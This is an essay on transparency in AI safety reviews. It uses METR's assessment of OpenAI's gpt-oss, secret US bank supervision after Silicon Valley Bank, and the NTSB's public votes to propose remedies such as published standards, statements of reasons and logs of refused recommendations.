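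OpenAI accepted recommendations from METR only if they concerned testing for catastrophic risks and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

OpenAI stated in its model card, the document published with the model, that it had incorporated nine. METR's own count comes to eight.

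| Type of recommendation | METR made | METR judged implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR counted eight recommendations as implemented, five of the six urgent ones and only three of the other 11. Its summary gives totals for the less urgent ones without naming each, so readers cannot tell from it which recommendation accounts for the difference between eight and nine. Still, outsiders usually learn far less than this. OpenAI explained in the model card which recommendations it had applied and why, and METR described what the company had done about each urgent one.

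OpenAI only partly followed the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". It first told METR that it made this judgement through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", meaning thresholds set in advance, for biological and chemical risks. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The two answers are compatible, since a company can weigh other evidence alongside a fixed threshold, but readers cannot tell how much the thresholds mattered.

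OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, and it had METR remove one passage that mentioned differences between the published paper on the tests and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The passage was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had responded on the criteria, so readers lost information about the standard. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said that the removal had not changed its conclusions.

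If OpenAI has good reasons not to publish its thresholds, it could show them to an outside reviewer before each round of tests. METR suggests this as a compromise when the tests change too often for permanent limits. OpenAI could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the thresholds, a short code that would no longer match if the thresholds were changed. A reviewer who saw the thresholds afterwards could then confirm that the company had not changed them to suit the results. Someone outside OpenAI would still have to read the thresholds to judge whether they are sensible, because a fingerprint cannot show that.

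### Secret bank supervision and public votes on accidents

Bank supervisors have worked in secret for much longer. In the United States they rate each bank and send it a list of problems to fix, but the bank may not normally publish the rating or the list. Depositors and investors therefore cannot question the supervisors' judgement, as the bank itself can.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. The Fed then published a review of its own supervision, which found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, roughly three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

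Supervisors also have a strong reason for secrecy unrelated to candour, because publishing a warning about a bank can start a run on it. And secrecy wasn't the only reason outsiders were slow to react to Silicon Valley Bank's problems. Its public accounts showed losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep, and any investor could have read them. But outsiders couldn't see that supervisors knew about the problems and were waiting, so no legislator could ask about the delay while there was still time to act. The Fed's inspector general had access to confidential records, but didn't publish its examination until six months after the bank failed.

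If an AI assessor warns a developer privately, this pattern could repeat, with the developer promising improvements, the assessor waiting, and outsiders learning of the warning after an accident. Publishing how many of a developer's safety fixes are overdue would not start a bank run, but also describing the faults might encourage attackers.

American accident investigators are much more open. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, has up to five members. In major cases its staff present their findings at a public meeting, where the members question them, propose changes and vote on the cause. A member who disagrees can add a statement to the report. In June 2025 the board held such a meeting to decide why a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and its findings criticised both Boeing and the federal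 regulator.

The board also publishes its recommendations and tracks whether the recipients carry them out. It cannot enforce them, so a public record of refusals is one of its main ways to impose a consequence. Its staff still write their drafts in private. A law that keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages gives members less reason to speak cautiously.

This shows that a technical safety body can vote in public and remain useful, but the comparison has limits. The board does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash, and it usually judges a past event rather than a product about to go on sale. It also settles most smaller cases without a public meeting. American open-meetings law generally bars a majority of members from discussing a case together in private, so they may leave more of the debate to their staff. Public votes would suit a statutory AI review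 board better than a small nonprofit working under a developer's contract.

### Matching remedies to the damage

Secrecy about deliberations does the most damage in six situations, each of which has a remedy that leaves most private conversations private.

| When secrecy does most damage | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers or the public do not know the rules | Published standards | Developers may aim just below the limit |
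| A decision restricts a developer or clears a dangerous model | A statement of reasons | Time to write it, and more material for lawsuits |
| The reviewers disagreed on something important | Recorded dissent, without names if necessary | The losing side will use it to attack the decision |
| The developer can ignore the advice | A log of recommendations refused | Assessors may make softer recommendations |
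| The reviewing body depends on the company it judges | Delayed release of votes and unattributed minutes | Some caution in discussion, and no help to people affected now |
| Publishing the reasons would itself be dangerous | An overseer with full access | Salaries, security checks and another possible leak |

Published standards and a statement of reasons should come first because they help the most people for the least effort. Once the pass mark is public, some developers will stop improving a model as soon as it passes, so the reviewing body must be able to act on unforeseen dangers that the standard does not cover, provided it explains the exception. Two pages of reasons would be enough for most decisions. The body should also give reasons for approvals, because a developer whose model passes has no motive to ask for them.

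Dissents are worth recording only when they could change how a reader acts. A reviewer who thinks the main test was invalid should be able to say so, but a dispute over the wording of a recommendation can be left out. A column in the Financial Express proposed that the record at least show that a material disagreement exists. This is a reasonable minimum for a panel so small that even an unattributed argument would identify its author.

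A log of refused recommendations gives a developer a reason to answer advice properly, but also a reason to narrow the assessor's task beforehand so that there are fewer recommendations to refuse. The log should therefore state the limits of the task, as METR did for gpt-oss. It should also include the developer's reason for each refusal, since some refusals will be sensible. If a recommendation would reveal a weakness, the log can give only the recommendation's subject until the developer has fixed the weakness.

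The Fed's five-year delay would be too long for AI, since the model, the reviewers and perhaps the company could all have changed by then. A year might be a better compromise for votes and unattributed minutes. They would usually be published after the release under review but before many of the assessors' next contracts, so a client or regulator could still consider an assessor's record. The delay should be longer if a reviewer is about to judge the same developer again, because the developer could otherwise use the minutes to work out how to influence that reviewer.

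An overseer is the most expensive remedy, and most voluntary reviews are too small to justify a permanent one. Several assessors could share an overseer and let it choose a few finished reviews to examine each year without warning. Governments that classify their standards have a stronger duty to provide an overseer, because classification leaves outsiders no other way to check their judgements. The overseer should at least be able to tell the public whether a written standard exists, whether officials applied it to every developer, and how often they made exceptions.
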